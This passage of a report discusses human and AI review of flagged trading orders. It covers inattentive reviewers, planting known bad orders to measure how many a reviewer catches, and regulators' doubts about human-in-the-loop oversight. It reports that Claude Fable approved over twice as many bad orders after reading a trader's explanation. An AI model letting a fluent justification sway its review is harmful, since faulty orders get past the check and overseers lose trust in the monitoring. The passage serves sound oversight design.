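A reviewer who approves all 104 flagged orders without reading them is right 96% of the time, because only 4 are faulty. The firm therefore cannot judge how carefully a reviewer works by counting correct decisions. It can instead add a few known bad orders to the queue and measure how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer reads the flags but recognises only 70% of the real faults, the firm stops an average of 2.8 of its 5 incoherent orders, instead of the 4 that were flagged. Long queues make inattention more likely, as with Citigroup's 711 warnings.

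A fluent reason could also make a reviewer less careful. Claude Fable accepted more than twice as many bad orders after it read the trader's explanation. People may react the same way, but Luo and colleagues did not test human reviewers. An easy precaution is to show the reviewer the inputs and the order, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the reason. The firm could also require the reviewer to record which figures they checked, as a similar instruction reduced Claude Fable's errors.

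Nobody could approve every decision of a busy agent. Reviewing 720 decisions a day at five minutes each would take 60 hours. The Bank of England (2026) reports that firms at roundtables in late 2025 said agents challenge the idea of a "human-in-the-loop". Several wanted more emphasis on monitoring outcomes, as FMSB does.

Some officials have since voiced similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. A month later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers, that relying on a person in the loop for all of an agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic", according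 to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. She added that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed.

The FCA speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* calls for clear accountability and "the right human oversight" of agents, and warns that investors will hesitate to delegate important decisions to systems they do not understand. A manager could provide this oversight without signing off every order, by approving the mandate and the thresholds for flags, having staff read the few orders on which independent evidence conflicts, and keeping the authority to switch the agent off. But a manager who is accountable for 720 decisions a day and does not see most of them depends on the tests, and so needs to know how often they miss planted faults.
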